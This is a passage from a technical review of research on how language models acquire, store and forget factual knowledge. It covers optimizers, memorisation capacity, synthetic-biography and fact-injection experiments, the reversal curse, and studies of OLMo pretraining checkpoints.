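Plain gradient descent writes the common fact 90 times as strongly as the rarer one. Adam's first step moves every weight that has a gradient by the same amount, so it writes both facts equally strongly.

Now change the vectors to (1, 1)/√2 for the common fact and (1, −1)/√2 for the rare one. The negative gradient becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.455 & 0.445 \\ 0.445 & 0.455 \end{pmatrix}.$$

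Adam's first step adds the same amount to all four weights. This update is a multiple of the common fact's outer product, so the matrix still returns zero for the rare fact's input. Whether Adam helps with the rare fact therefore depends on how the vectors are oriented relative to the coordinate axes.

Muon, an optimiser from 2024, removes this dependence by treating the matrix as a whole. It accumulates gradients over recent steps and uses the singular value decomposition to split the result into outer products of mutually perpendicular vectors, each with its own strength. It then sets all the nonzero strengths to 1 and adds the products back together. In the example, Muon would write the two facts equally strongly with either set of vectors.

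Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that Muon trains language models faster than Adam because it learns rare associations better. Real text contains a few very common associations and many rare ones. They prove that in a one-layer linear memory, Muon learns common and rare associations at a balanced rate whatever the embeddings, while Adam can leave large differences between them. In an experiment on a knowledge task with the same kind of imbalance, both optimisers did well on common classes and Muon did better on rare ones.

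They also trained a 160-million-parameter language model with Muon on some matrices and Adam on the rest. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Original MLP design | Gated MLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| Attention matrices that determine where to attend | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| Attention matrices that determine what to copy | 3.764 | 3.687 |
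| Second MLP matrix | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| All MLP matrices and those that determine what to copy | 3.586 | 3.531 |
| All | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Using Muon on the MLP matrices and the attention matrices that determine what to copy gave about 95% of the full improvement in both designs. Using it on the second MLP matrix alone gave 62% in the original design but only 27% in the gated one. Wang and colleagues chose the combination because these matrices had gained most when they tried Muon on one group at a time. Earlier work had described the same matrices as associative memories. The results fit that description but don't prove it, because MLP layers have more weights than attention layers and could benefit more for that reason. The two groups of attention matrices allow a fairer comparison because they are the same size, and they benefited very differently.

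If the effect on rare associations also holds in large models, two models with the same design and training text but different optimizers could differ in which rare facts they store. Findings about where Adam-trained models store facts might then not apply to models trained with Muon.

### Context as a temporary weight update

The dual form turns weights into a memory of past inputs, and Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, do the reverse, turning earlier text in a prompt into a change of weights. Let *a* be the vector that attention passes to the MLP layer at some token without that earlier text, and *a*′ the vector with it. If one adds

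$$\Delta W_1 = \frac{a^{\top}(a' - a)\,W_1}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

to the first matrix, then *a*(*W*₁ + Δ*W*₁) = *a*′*W*₁, so the changed layer gives the same output without the text as the original layer gives with it. The change has rank one, like a ROME edit, and is the smallest that achieves this. (With residual connections, the equivalence also needs an added vector.) Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to all token positions, later blocks and layer normalisation, and confirmed it on small regression tasks. Dherin and colleagues also describe the effect of successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of added changes can take that form. The equivalence holds even for untrained weights, and the model never computes the change. The change is also different for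 each token, and the weights themselves are the same after the prompt as before it.

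## Experiments that control the training data

Researchers can train a language model on facts they have invented. They then know how many times each fact appeared in the training text, in which words and among what other text, and they can vary these conditions one at a time. Nobody knows how often, or in how many wordings, a large model's training text states a real fact, such as that Paris is in France. Even when a developer publishes the text, it is too long to count every mention. A model may also answer a question about a real fact correctly only because the same question was in its training data.

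Experiments that control the training data can show how training text affects what a model retains, but they rarely show which weights store it. Most measure only the model's predictions. A few also examine hidden states or attention, and one removes the MLP layers before training to see whether a model can learn facts without them.

### Rewording and extraction

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: date and city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. A biography states each attribute in one sentence, drawn from about 50 templates, such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." They trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture on these biographies alone, for 540 passes. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the same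 questions about the other half, who had appeared in its training data only in their biographies.

When trained on one fixed biography per person, the model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Most of the correct answers were dates of birth, which always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the training data. Varying the text helped the model answer more questions.

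| Biographies in the training text | Test questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, sentences always in the same order | 9.7 |
| One, sentences shuffled once | 4.4 |
| One wording in five shuffled orders | 70 |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41 |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6 |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear classifiers to predict the attributes from the model's final hidden states at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers predicted the employer with only 2% accuracy until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding sentences instead of from the person's name. A question contains only the name, so it lacks the input the model needs. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions of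 each biography, the classifiers could predict nearly all the attributes before the biography had stated any of them.

Both models had stored the employer, but they needed different inputs to retrieve it. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues had found many associations in the hidden state at the subject's last token. The biography experiment suggests that a model stores facts this way only if its training text varies enough, as web text about famous subjects usually does. The experiment provides evidence about hidden states, not MLP weights. Its classifiers were also trained together with a small change to the embeddings, so they did not read an entirely unmodified model.

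Varying the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the others. Mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. With this mixed training, the model first learned the answers from the questions and later connected them to the biographies.

Models similar to BERT failed the test no matter how varied the text was, unless the answer was a single word or several independent words. Most of the early evidence on knowledge neurons comes from BERT, so it may not apply to longer answers.

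### How many bits a weight holds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, used the same kind of biographies to measure how much a model can store. They calculated the stored information from the model's loss, counting only the names and attributes and ignoring the rest of the wording. For *N* people and a model with *P* parameters, the result in bits per parameter is

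$$R = \frac{N}{P}\big(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - p_1 - p_2\big),$$

where *N*₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the model's average losses on a person's name and attributes, converted to bits.

One person's attributes contain log₂ *S*₀ ≈ 47.6 bits. If the model has learned them perfectly, *p*₂ is zero and all of these bits count. The employer, one of 263 possibilities, accounts for about 8 of them, and a model that gives the right employer a probability of one half gets credit for 7. With 100,000 people, perfect knowledge of the names adds 10.6 bits per person, which brings the total to about 5.8 million bits. A model with 2.9 million parameters that had learned all of this would score 2 bits per parameter.

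The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people, showing each fact 1,000 times. The best models stored at least 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference. When each fact was shown only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Each mention of a fact counts as one exposure, whatever the wording, so one pass through a large web collection can include thousands of exposures to a well-known fact and none to an obscure one.

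Models trained on biographies reworded for every exposure stored slightly more than models trained on a single fixed biography per person, probably because the latter also used capacity to memorise the sentences. Fine-tuning on questions confirmed that the models trained on reworded text could use most of what they had stored.

Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 after training lost almost none of the stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits lost more than half. After 1,000 exposures, a model with 32 experts per MLP layer stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary one, although it used 8.8% of its parameters for any one token. Models with many experts can therefore spread facts over nearly all their weights.

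By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model that saw every fact often enough could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of factual capacity, cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, who calculated that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all of Wikidata in 100 passes.

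### Models with small MLP layers or none

If a model stores facts in its MLP layers, a model without them should store very few. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training two variants of GPT-2 from scratch on the biographies. One had MLP layers a quarter of the normal size, with a hidden width of *d* instead of 4*d*. The other had no MLP layers.

| MLP layers | Bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures | Bits per parameter after 100 exposures |
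|---|---|---|
| Full size | About 2 | About 1 |
| A quarter of full size | About 2 | About 1 |
| None | About 2 | Lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

A transformer without MLP layers can still store facts, and with enough training it stores as many per parameter as a transformer with MLP layers. When each fact appears only a limited number of times in training, MLP layers help the model learn faster. This matters for real models, which may be trained on an obscure fact fewer than 100 times.

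Removing the MLP layers still reduces the total a model can store, because the score is per parameter and fewer parameters remain. At the same depth and width, the variant without MLP layers has a third of the non-embedding weights, so it can store about a third as many facts.

The result is also weak evidence about where an ordinary model stores its facts. The variant had no MLP layers, so it had to store everything in its attention layers and embeddings. A model with both kinds of layer might still put most of its facts in the MLP layers. Allen-Zhu and Li think this unlikely, because attention layers are similar in size and can also store knowledge. The simplest explanation of the constant ratio is that attention and MLP weights each hold about 2 bits. But MLP layers have two thirds of the weights in each block, so they could store all the facts if each weight held about 3 bits, and the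 experiment doesn't rule this out.

Allen-Zhu and Li also mention that removing the last of a model's *L* layers could destroy much more than 1/*L* of its knowledge when the model was near its capacity. They compare this to a safe with a combination lock. The result is hard to judge because they left the experiment out of the paper. Later layers also depend on what earlier ones produce, and a model can lose access to facts that are still in its remaining weights.

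Gated MLP layers made no difference to how much models stored after 1,000 exposures, except in very small models. After 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral models. Replacing LLaMA's gated layers with the original ungated design closed most of the gap in larger models. Shazeer had found that gated layers predict held-out text slightly better, but a model can predict better on average and still learn moderately rare facts more slowly.

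### Why another estimate is higher

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Their measure is the length of the data in bits minus its length when the trained model helps to compress it:

$$\mathrm{mem} = N S \log_2 V - \left(-\sum \log_2 p\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of strings, *S* the length of each (64 tokens), *V* the vocabulary size (2,048) and *p* the probability the model gives each actual token. A random string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general rule can help predict it, so a model can encode it in fewer bits only by memorising some of it. As the team increased the number of strings, the total number of bits a model memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. For a model with a million parameters, that capacity would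 be about 3.6 million bits, or some 5,100 strings.

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | English biographies | Random tokens |
| Information counted | Names and attributes | Every token |
| Parameters | 1 million to 500 million | 100,000 to 20 million |
| Longest training | 1,000 exposures per fact | A million steps with 2,048 strings each |
| Bits per parameter | About 2 | About 3.6 |

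The two figures measure different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences, which take up weights but don't count towards its score. It must also retrieve an employer from a name in many contexts, while a model trained on strings only has to continue each string from the exact tokens before it. Training time may matter too, since on Morris and colleagues' schedule a model would see each of 5,100 strings about 400,000 times. Nobody has changed these conditions one by one, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference between the figures.

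The lower figure comes from the losses. Allen-Zhu and Li tested quantization, the rounding of weights to fewer bits, separately, but Morris and colleagues mistakenly describe the figure as an estimate from quantization. Both teams found that extra precision adds little capacity. In the experiment with random tokens, doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits during training raised the average capacity from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

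Neither measure separates MLP layers from the rest of the model or indicates how the weights store the information.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary web text memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With still more data, they memorised less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better. Large models are trained on data that far exceeds their capacity. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 25 billion bits, or one bit for every 235 tokens in a training run as long as Olmo 3's. It can therefore store only a small part of the details in its training text.

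### Useful facts among other text

Real training text mixes facts worth learning with much that isn't. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by taking only an eighth of the training tokens from the biographies they would test. The rest came from biographies of a separate pool of 100 million people, most of whom appeared at most once. With 100 exposures to each tested biography, the model stored up to 20 times less information from them than it did without the extra text. With 300 exposures, it still stored 3 times less than a model trained on the tested biographies alone for 100 exposures each, and with 1,000 exposures it stored 1.3 times less.

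When the extra text repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the loss disappeared. The form of the gradient suggests an explanation, though the experiment did not test it. Once the model has learned those 1,000 people, its error vectors on their biographies are close to zero, so those biographies hardly change the weights. Biographies of new people keep producing large errors, and each leads to an update that can interfere with the useful facts.

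Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, even though the model was given no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, which would be easy to do in a real training run. The weights a model uses to store a fact thus depend on the surrounding text as well as on the number of exposures.

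### Injecting facts into a pretraining run

A model trained only on biographies differs greatly from a general language model. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) instead continued training OLMo, an open model whose developers had published its checkpoints, optimiser states and data. They started from checkpoints of the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions that had seen about 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. They added passages containing invented facts about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars led by someone called Zorgon, to the normal training batches.

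Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time. The team used 1,800 test sentences, each ending in a phrase that the model should predict. A third repeated a sentence from a passage, a third paraphrased one, and a third required combining information from several sentences.

After each exposure, the log probability of the correct phrase rose over a few steps and then began to fall. The rise was gradual because the optimiser's running averages spread each gradient over many steps. A gain of 0.7 in log probability doubles a phrase's probability, but that only takes a phrase from one in a million to two in a million. A model therefore needs repeated exposures before it can state an unfamiliar fact, and each exposure has to come before the model loses too much of the previous gain.

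Exact sentences gained most, paraphrases less, and sentences that combined information least. To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues divided the gain that remained after *t* steps by the gain at its peak. Plotted against the logarithm of *t*, this share fell roughly along a straight line:

$$\Delta \mathcal{R} \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The model forgets about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The team calls this a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of the step count is logarithmic decay.

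Identical repetitions gave larger gains than paraphrased ones on all three kinds of test, but the model usually forgot them faster. After 2,000 steps, the gains from the two were about equal. At the checkpoint with 500 billion tokens, the decay constant *a* for exact sentences was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrased ones. For combined information, it was 0.20 and 0.15. At the last checkpoint, however, combined information faded faster after paraphrased repetitions (0.19) than after identical ones (0.16).

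The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. Training on more text did not increase these gains, which suggests that later checkpoints do not learn new facts faster. They forgot identical passages more slowly, but only because the learning rate was lower by then.

The team also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, so that each passage made up a larger share of it. The gains per exposure were larger but faded much sooner. Chang and colleagues conclude that every training setup has a longest interval between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact. The model would never learn rarer facts well enough to state them, however long training lasts. This would explain why models have little knowledge of obscure subjects, but the team extrapolated the limit by extending the fitted lines to the point where nothing would remain, and didn't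 test facts with such long gaps between exposures.

The injection experiment shows how a real pretraining run changes predictions of a fact, but it does not show which weights changed. The fall in probability also doesn't prove that the weights no longer store the fact. The dual form of a weight matrix includes a sum of its training updates, and the update from the passage can still be in that sum while later updates outweigh it.

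### The plateau before the first facts

Small gains start to accumulate only once a model can connect a name with what the text says about it. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed this early period in a model with 8 layers and 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They adapted the synthetic biographies so that the name and type of attribute always came before the answer, which let them track knowledge through the loss on the answer alone. They also held out some templates for each person so that they would not mistake reciting a memorised sentence for knowledge.

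The model quickly learned how common each answer was overall. Its loss then stayed at the level of a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. It began to learn where each person was born or worked only after this plateau. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The same three phases appeared with other model sizes, learning rates and batch sizes, and even in recurrent models, which don't use attention.

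Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau is the time the transformer takes to build the attention pattern it needs for recall. The error at "Shanghai", for instance, can reach the MLP layers at the person's name only through attention. While the model attends mostly to words like "native of", most of the error goes to the wrong positions, and the layers that should link the name to the city receive little useful gradient.

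To test this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model but replaced its attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of an earlier run. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau. Patterns from the first 1,000 steps, when the earlier model was learning overall frequencies, were worse than those of an untrained model. This is good evidence that attention limits how soon facts enter the weights. The experiment does not show that the facts then enter the MLP layers; Zucchet and colleagues take that from earlier work on recall.

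Uneven data shortened the plateau. If a few people appear very often, the model soon has enough examples to learn the attention pattern, which then works for everyone else. But rare people appear less often than they would in balanced data, so the model takes longer to learn about them. The best distribution was therefore more uneven when there were more people to learn or fewer steps to learn them in. Changing the distribution during training worked better than keeping it fixed, because it combined a short plateau with fast learning afterwards.

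### Fine-tuning on new facts

Adding facts to a model after pretraining takes less compute than including them from the start, but it can damage the knowledge the model already has. Gekhman and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning a model on a mixture of questions it could already answer and questions it could not. The model learned the new answers more slowly, and as it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions wrongly. They measured only the model's answers, so the result does not show which weights caused the errors.

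Zucchet and colleagues found related problems in a model trained on biographies. As soon as the model started learning about individuals, it began to make overconfident predictions about people it had never seen. When they fine-tuned it on new people, it quickly lost facts about the old ones. They attribute this loss to damage to the associative memories in the MLP layers. Their explanation fits the theory of forgetting by interference, and is more specific about MLP layers than those from studies that measure only the model's answers.

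A model that can no longer produce an answer may still recognise it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on 150 invented facts, each in ten paraphrases. They tested whether the models could answer a question ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and whether they could judge if a proposed answer was correct. The models learned to judge answers before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and stayed higher.

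Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Fine-tuning had apparently added a second association without removing the first. These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the two answers depend on different weights. They do show that testing only what a model produces can overstate how much it has lost.

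### The reversal curse

A model trained on "Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996" may be able to give her birthday but not name her when asked who was born on that date. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", where A was a name, and found that, given B, the models were no more likely to produce A than a random name.

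The gradient calculations of Katz and colleagues make this less surprising. When the model is trained to predict the date at the end of the sentence, the gradient step writes the context into an MLP layer's keys and shifts its values towards promoting the date. To answer the reversed question, the layer would need a key that responds to the date and a value that promotes the name. The sentence doesn't train this, because the name comes first and the model never has to predict it from the date. ROME edits have the same limitation. However, this explanation is inferred from how training works, and the fine-tuning experiment measured only outputs.

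Allen-Zhu and Li cite evidence that rewriting training text can help models answer reversed questions. If some sentences begin with the date and end with the name, the model gets training in both directions. Experiments on new facts therefore need to control the order of the information as well as the wording. Davidson and colleagues' two example sentences about the invented disease both mention the disease before the cure, as does their question, so these examples do not test reversal.

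### Which known facts support new ones

Some facts that a model can already state are more useful than others for learning something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by giving existing answers arbitrary new labels. In one case, they labelled every place in Europe "crab" and every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places, describing the labels as emblems in a novel and never mentioning continents. They then checked whether the model, having learned that Paris goes with "crab", would give Munich the same label.

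Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations in 11 open models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, updating all the weights for 20 passes over the training data. Every model perfectly learned its training labels, but its accuracy on new subjects varied between relations. Before fine-tuning, they had trained a linear classifier to predict the original answer, such as the continent, from the hidden state at the subject's last token. To keep the classifier simple, they first reduced each hidden state to 16 numbers.

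The accuracy of this classifier predicted how well the new labels would generalise. Within each model, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original answers, the number of subjects and answers, and how often the subjects occurred in pretraining text. The classifier also helped to explain mistakes. When a model gave a subject the wrong label, such as giving Munich the label for Asia, the answer behind that label was more often among the classifier's top answers for the subject than among the model's own top answers before fine-tuning.

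This result extends the finding from the synthetic biographies to facts that models learned from ordinary text. In both cases, fine-tuning could build on an attribute that was easy to read from the hidden state at the name. But Mehri and Schütze did not change how readable a relation was, so they showed a strong association but not that readability causes fine-tuning to succeed. Fine-tuning on a single label may amount to learning a nearly linear readout, which would explain why the classifier predicts its success. Attention and MLP layers both contribute to the hidden states that the classifier reads, so the information about a continent could come from either.

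## Models observed during pretraining

The developers of a few open models publish copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. OLMo-7B has a checkpoint every 500 steps early in training and every 1,000 steps later. Checkpoints let researchers examine a model's internals at many points in a real training run, where the text was not designed for the experiment.

Checkpoints can show the order of events. If a model answers most questions about capitals by step 25,000 and an attention head changes its role at step 40,000, the new role didn't produce those early answers. Checkpoints can also show that two quantities rise or fall together, but this is weak evidence that one causes the other. In 1,000 steps OLMo-7B processes about 4 billion tokens and nearly every weight changes, so anything that drifts steadily during training will correlate with anything else that does. Finding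 a cause takes an intervention. For example, Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of an older one. Most checkpoint studies also follow only one run per model, and a second run might develop differently.

### When facts appear

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, from step 5,000 to step 200,000, and in the finished model at about step 652,000. The facts covered ten relations. In seven, the answers were mostly places, such as a country's capital, and in the other three they were people, such as a film's director.

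The model gave the right first token for 80% of the facts about places by step 25,000, but didn't reach that level for the facts about people until step 70,000. Hakimi and colleagues think names of people are harder because there are more prominent people than prominent places to choose from. The gap could be explained just as well by how often the names appear in text. By their count, the subjects and answers in the place group occur about 92,000 times each on average in a large text collection, compared with about 2,000 times for those in the people group.

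The sample included only facts to which the finished model gave a probability above 75%. This made the facts easy to trace, but it also guaranteed high accuracy at the end of training. A fact that the model learned at step 50,000 but had lost by the end would have been excluded.

*LMEnt* (2025) counts the facts a model learns and forgets in each interval of 20,000 steps, grouped by how often they occur in the training text. The counts peak in the last interval, when the learning rate is lowest. Even a small update can push a fact across the threshold for being known if it is already close. Smaller updates may also stop disturbing associations that earlier training had almost established. The counts can't show whether the peak comes from these effects or from other changes late in the run.

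Models can also learn to recognise a fact before they can recall it. Davidson and colleagues found that, during fine-tuning, models could judge an answer before they could produce it. The OLMo checkpoints show something similar in pretraining. At step 5,000, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens for every question about a country's official language, but it was not the most likely token for all of them until step 20,000. For people's names, too, the right answer was usually in the top ten well before it was reliably first. "Portuguese" could be in the top ten merely because it is a common language, so a place there is not quite recognition. Still, these results suggest that much of the later learning consists of ranking the right answer above the alternatives.

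### The roles of attention heads and MLP layers

Hakimi and colleagues also examined which parts of OLMo-7B produce these answers and whether those parts change during training. For each predicted token, they worked backwards from the output through the model, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold. The remaining attention heads and MLP layers formed the circuit for that token. Unlike causal tracing, this method requires little enough compute to repeat for 40 checkpoints.

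They then assigned roles by how often a component appeared in these circuits. An attention head is

- general if it is in the circuit for more than 10% of all tokens in the test sentences, averaged over facts;
- an entity head if it passes the same threshold only for the tokens of subjects and answers;
- a relation-answer head if it does so only for the answers of a particular relation;
- an answer-specific head if it does so only for the answer to a single fact.

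A head that qualifies for several roles is assigned the broadest one. For example, a head that helps predict "Ottawa" and other capitals but little else is a relation-answer head. A head that qualifies for no role counts as deactivated.

Of the model's 1,024 heads, 113 were active at the first checkpoint and 423 in the finished model. Most of the heads active at first were general, and the number of general heads rose from 94 to 233. The more specialised heads mostly came later, with relation-answer heads rising from 8 to 78 and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99.

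General heads were also the most stable, with 95% keeping their role from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 72% of relation-answer heads and 48% of answer-specific heads. Another 29% of answer-specific heads became deactivated. Hakimi and colleagues stress that even the last checkpoint before the final model shared few answer-specific heads with it, with an overlap of only 0.2. But that checkpoint is from step 200,000, about 450,000 steps before the end of training.

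The MLP layers looked much steadier. All 32 were active throughout, and most were general. Around steps 35,000 to 40,000, when accuracy passed 80%, many became relation-answer layers, and some later switched back. On average, 93% of general layers and 87% of relation-answer layers kept their role from one checkpoint to the next. Hakimi and colleagues' counts for individual layers show plenty of switching in both halves of the model, although they write that switches nearly disappear from the middle layers onwards.

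Much of this steadiness could come from the method. Hakimi and colleagues counted an MLP layer as having a role only if it passed a threshold of 90%, not 10%, and they treated each layer's thousands of neurons as a single unit. A unit that large contributes to almost every token, whatever its individual neurons do. They acknowledge both problems.

A stable role also doesn't imply stable contents. Between two checkpoints, an MLP layer could replace every association it stores and still contribute to nearly every prediction. These results show when the layer takes part in recall, but not what it has stored.

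### Knowledge entropy

A closer look at the MLP layers requires a measure that uses their neurons. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, proposed one based on the key-value reading. They treat the values of neurons as memory vectors and ask how evenly the model draws on them. Let *ā*ᵢ be the absolute activation of neuron *i*, averaged over all the tokens in a sample of text. Within each layer *l*, they turn these averages into shares and compute the entropy of the shares, then add up the layers:

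$$q_i = \frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_j \bar a_j}, \qquad H_l = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i, \qquad H = \sum_l H_l$$

They call *H* the model's knowledge entropy. For a layer of four neurons with equal averages, every share is 0.25 and the entropy is log 4 ≈ 1.39, the highest possible value. If one neuron has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the entropy is 0.94.

Knowledge entropy fell steadily over pretraining in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo. It fell in every layer, and fell most in the last. The trend was the same on biomedical abstracts, web text and the original training data. The trend also held when negative activations were counted as zero.

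The fall was small, however, with values between about 143.3 and 143.9 in the 1-billion-parameter model. Perfectly even use of its 16 layers of 8,192 neurons would give 16 × log 8,192 ≈ 144.2. A drop of 0.6 spread evenly over the layers is like going from about 8,050 equally active neurons per layer to about 7,750. Even the finished model uses its neurons very evenly by this measure.

The measure also averages over tokens before it computes the entropy, so it can't show how many neurons a single prediction uses. If half the neurons were active only for texts about geography and the other half only for music, a balanced sample could still give the maximum entropy. A decline in *H* means that activity over a whole body of text has become less even across neurons, not that the model recalls each fact with fewer neurons.

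### Learning and forgetting new text

Kim and colleagues suspected that this narrowing makes it harder to teach a model new things. They took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining and trained each on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts. They mixed in 130 passages about invented entities from Chang and colleagues' dataset, presenting 70 of them in ten paraphrases each and the other 60 once.

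Learning was the percentage by which the average log probability of the correct phrases moved towards zero. Forgetting was the percentage drop in average score on six benchmarks, which mostly test science and common sense. The table gives results for the 1-billion-parameter model at two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Measure (%) | Checkpoint at step 118,000 | 369,000 | 554,000 | 738,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
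| 0.0004 | Learning | 25.2 | 24.8 | 21.4 | 18.8 |
| 0.0004 | Forgetting | 10.5 | 12.9 | 17.0 | 19.5 |
| 0.0001 | Learning | 21.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| 0.0001 | Forgetting | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

At the higher rate, which Kim and colleagues used for their main results, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. The final checkpoint ended with lower probabilities than it started with for the passages that appeared only once. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend adding new knowledge to a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining rather than to the finished model.

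These correlations are very high, but they come from a few checkpoints in one training run. Attention entropy, the entropy of next-token predictions and the learning rate all fell over the same period. Pythia-1.4B, which had a much shorter training run, is evidence against a simple link, because its knowledge entropy also fell but its capacity to learn new facts appears to have improved. Kim and colleagues attribute this improvement to the influence of randomly initialised weights early in training. If they are right, entropy can at most explain the decline in learning after that early period.

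Another possible explanation for the decline in learning is the learning rate used to resume training. At the lower rate of 0.0001, the decline disappeared, and the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the one from step 118,000. Forgetting still increased, but from a much lower level. The final checkpoint had reached the end of its schedule, where the learning rate was lowest, so resuming at 0.0004 may have disrupted it more than the earlier ones. In a run with a batch 16 times as large, the final checkpoint collapsed, which Kim and colleagues attribute to raising the learning rate too quickly. Chang and colleagues, who injected facts into OLMo's own pretraining, found that later checkpoints learned no better than earlier ones, but they did not see such a steep decline.

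Kim and colleagues explain the link through the gradient. As in the analysis by Katz and colleagues, the update to a neuron's value is proportional to its activation, so if activity is concentrated in fewer neurons, new facts would repeatedly overwrite the same values. But the experiments used a version of Adam, which removes much of the difference in update size between active and inactive neurons.

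### Reactivating unused neurons

Kim and colleagues also tested the idea by changing the model. In each layer of the final checkpoint they selected the half of the neurons with the lowest average activation. They multiplied each selected neuron's weights in the up matrix by

$$u_i = q\,\frac{\text{mean of } \bar a \text{ in the layer}}{\bar a_i}$$

and then trained the model on the new text as before. In a gated layer a neuron's activation is proportional to its up weights, so this factor scales the activation directly. If the layer's mean is 0.2 and a neuron's average is 0.05, then *q* = 1 multiplies the weights by 4 and brings the neuron up to the mean. With *q* = 2 it would rise to twice the mean.

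The final checkpoint generally learned more and forgot less than the unmodified one when *q* was 1 or above, but did worse on both when *q* was 0.5, which made most of the selected neurons even less active. Softening the attention weights instead, so that attention was more spread out, helped less with learning and generally less with forgetting.

This is better evidence than the correlations because Kim and colleagues changed the neurons' activity themselves. But besides raising entropy, the change alters what the model computes before any new training and enlarges the gradients for the values of the selected neurons. Either effect might have caused the improvement.

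Neuron activity matters in this experiment, but a model's capacity to learn doesn't depend on knowledge entropy alone. The modified model still did worse than earlier checkpoints with similar entropy. The same change, with *q* = 2, made checkpoints from steps 118,000 and 369,000 perform worse after the new training than they did without the change. Reactivating 90% of the neurons in the final checkpoint, with *q* = 1, also hurt performance.

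### Important neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models

OLMo is a dense model, meaning that all its MLP weights process every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP layer into experts, as the largest Qwen3.5 model does, and a router picks *k* of them for each token. The output of the layer is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

$$\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{top } k} g_e(x)\,\mathrm{MLP}_e(x)$$

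Here *g*ₑ(*x*) is the weight the router gives to expert *e*. OLMoE, an open model with published checkpoints, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and the router picks 8 per layer for each token. About 1.3 billion of its 7 billion parameters are active per token.

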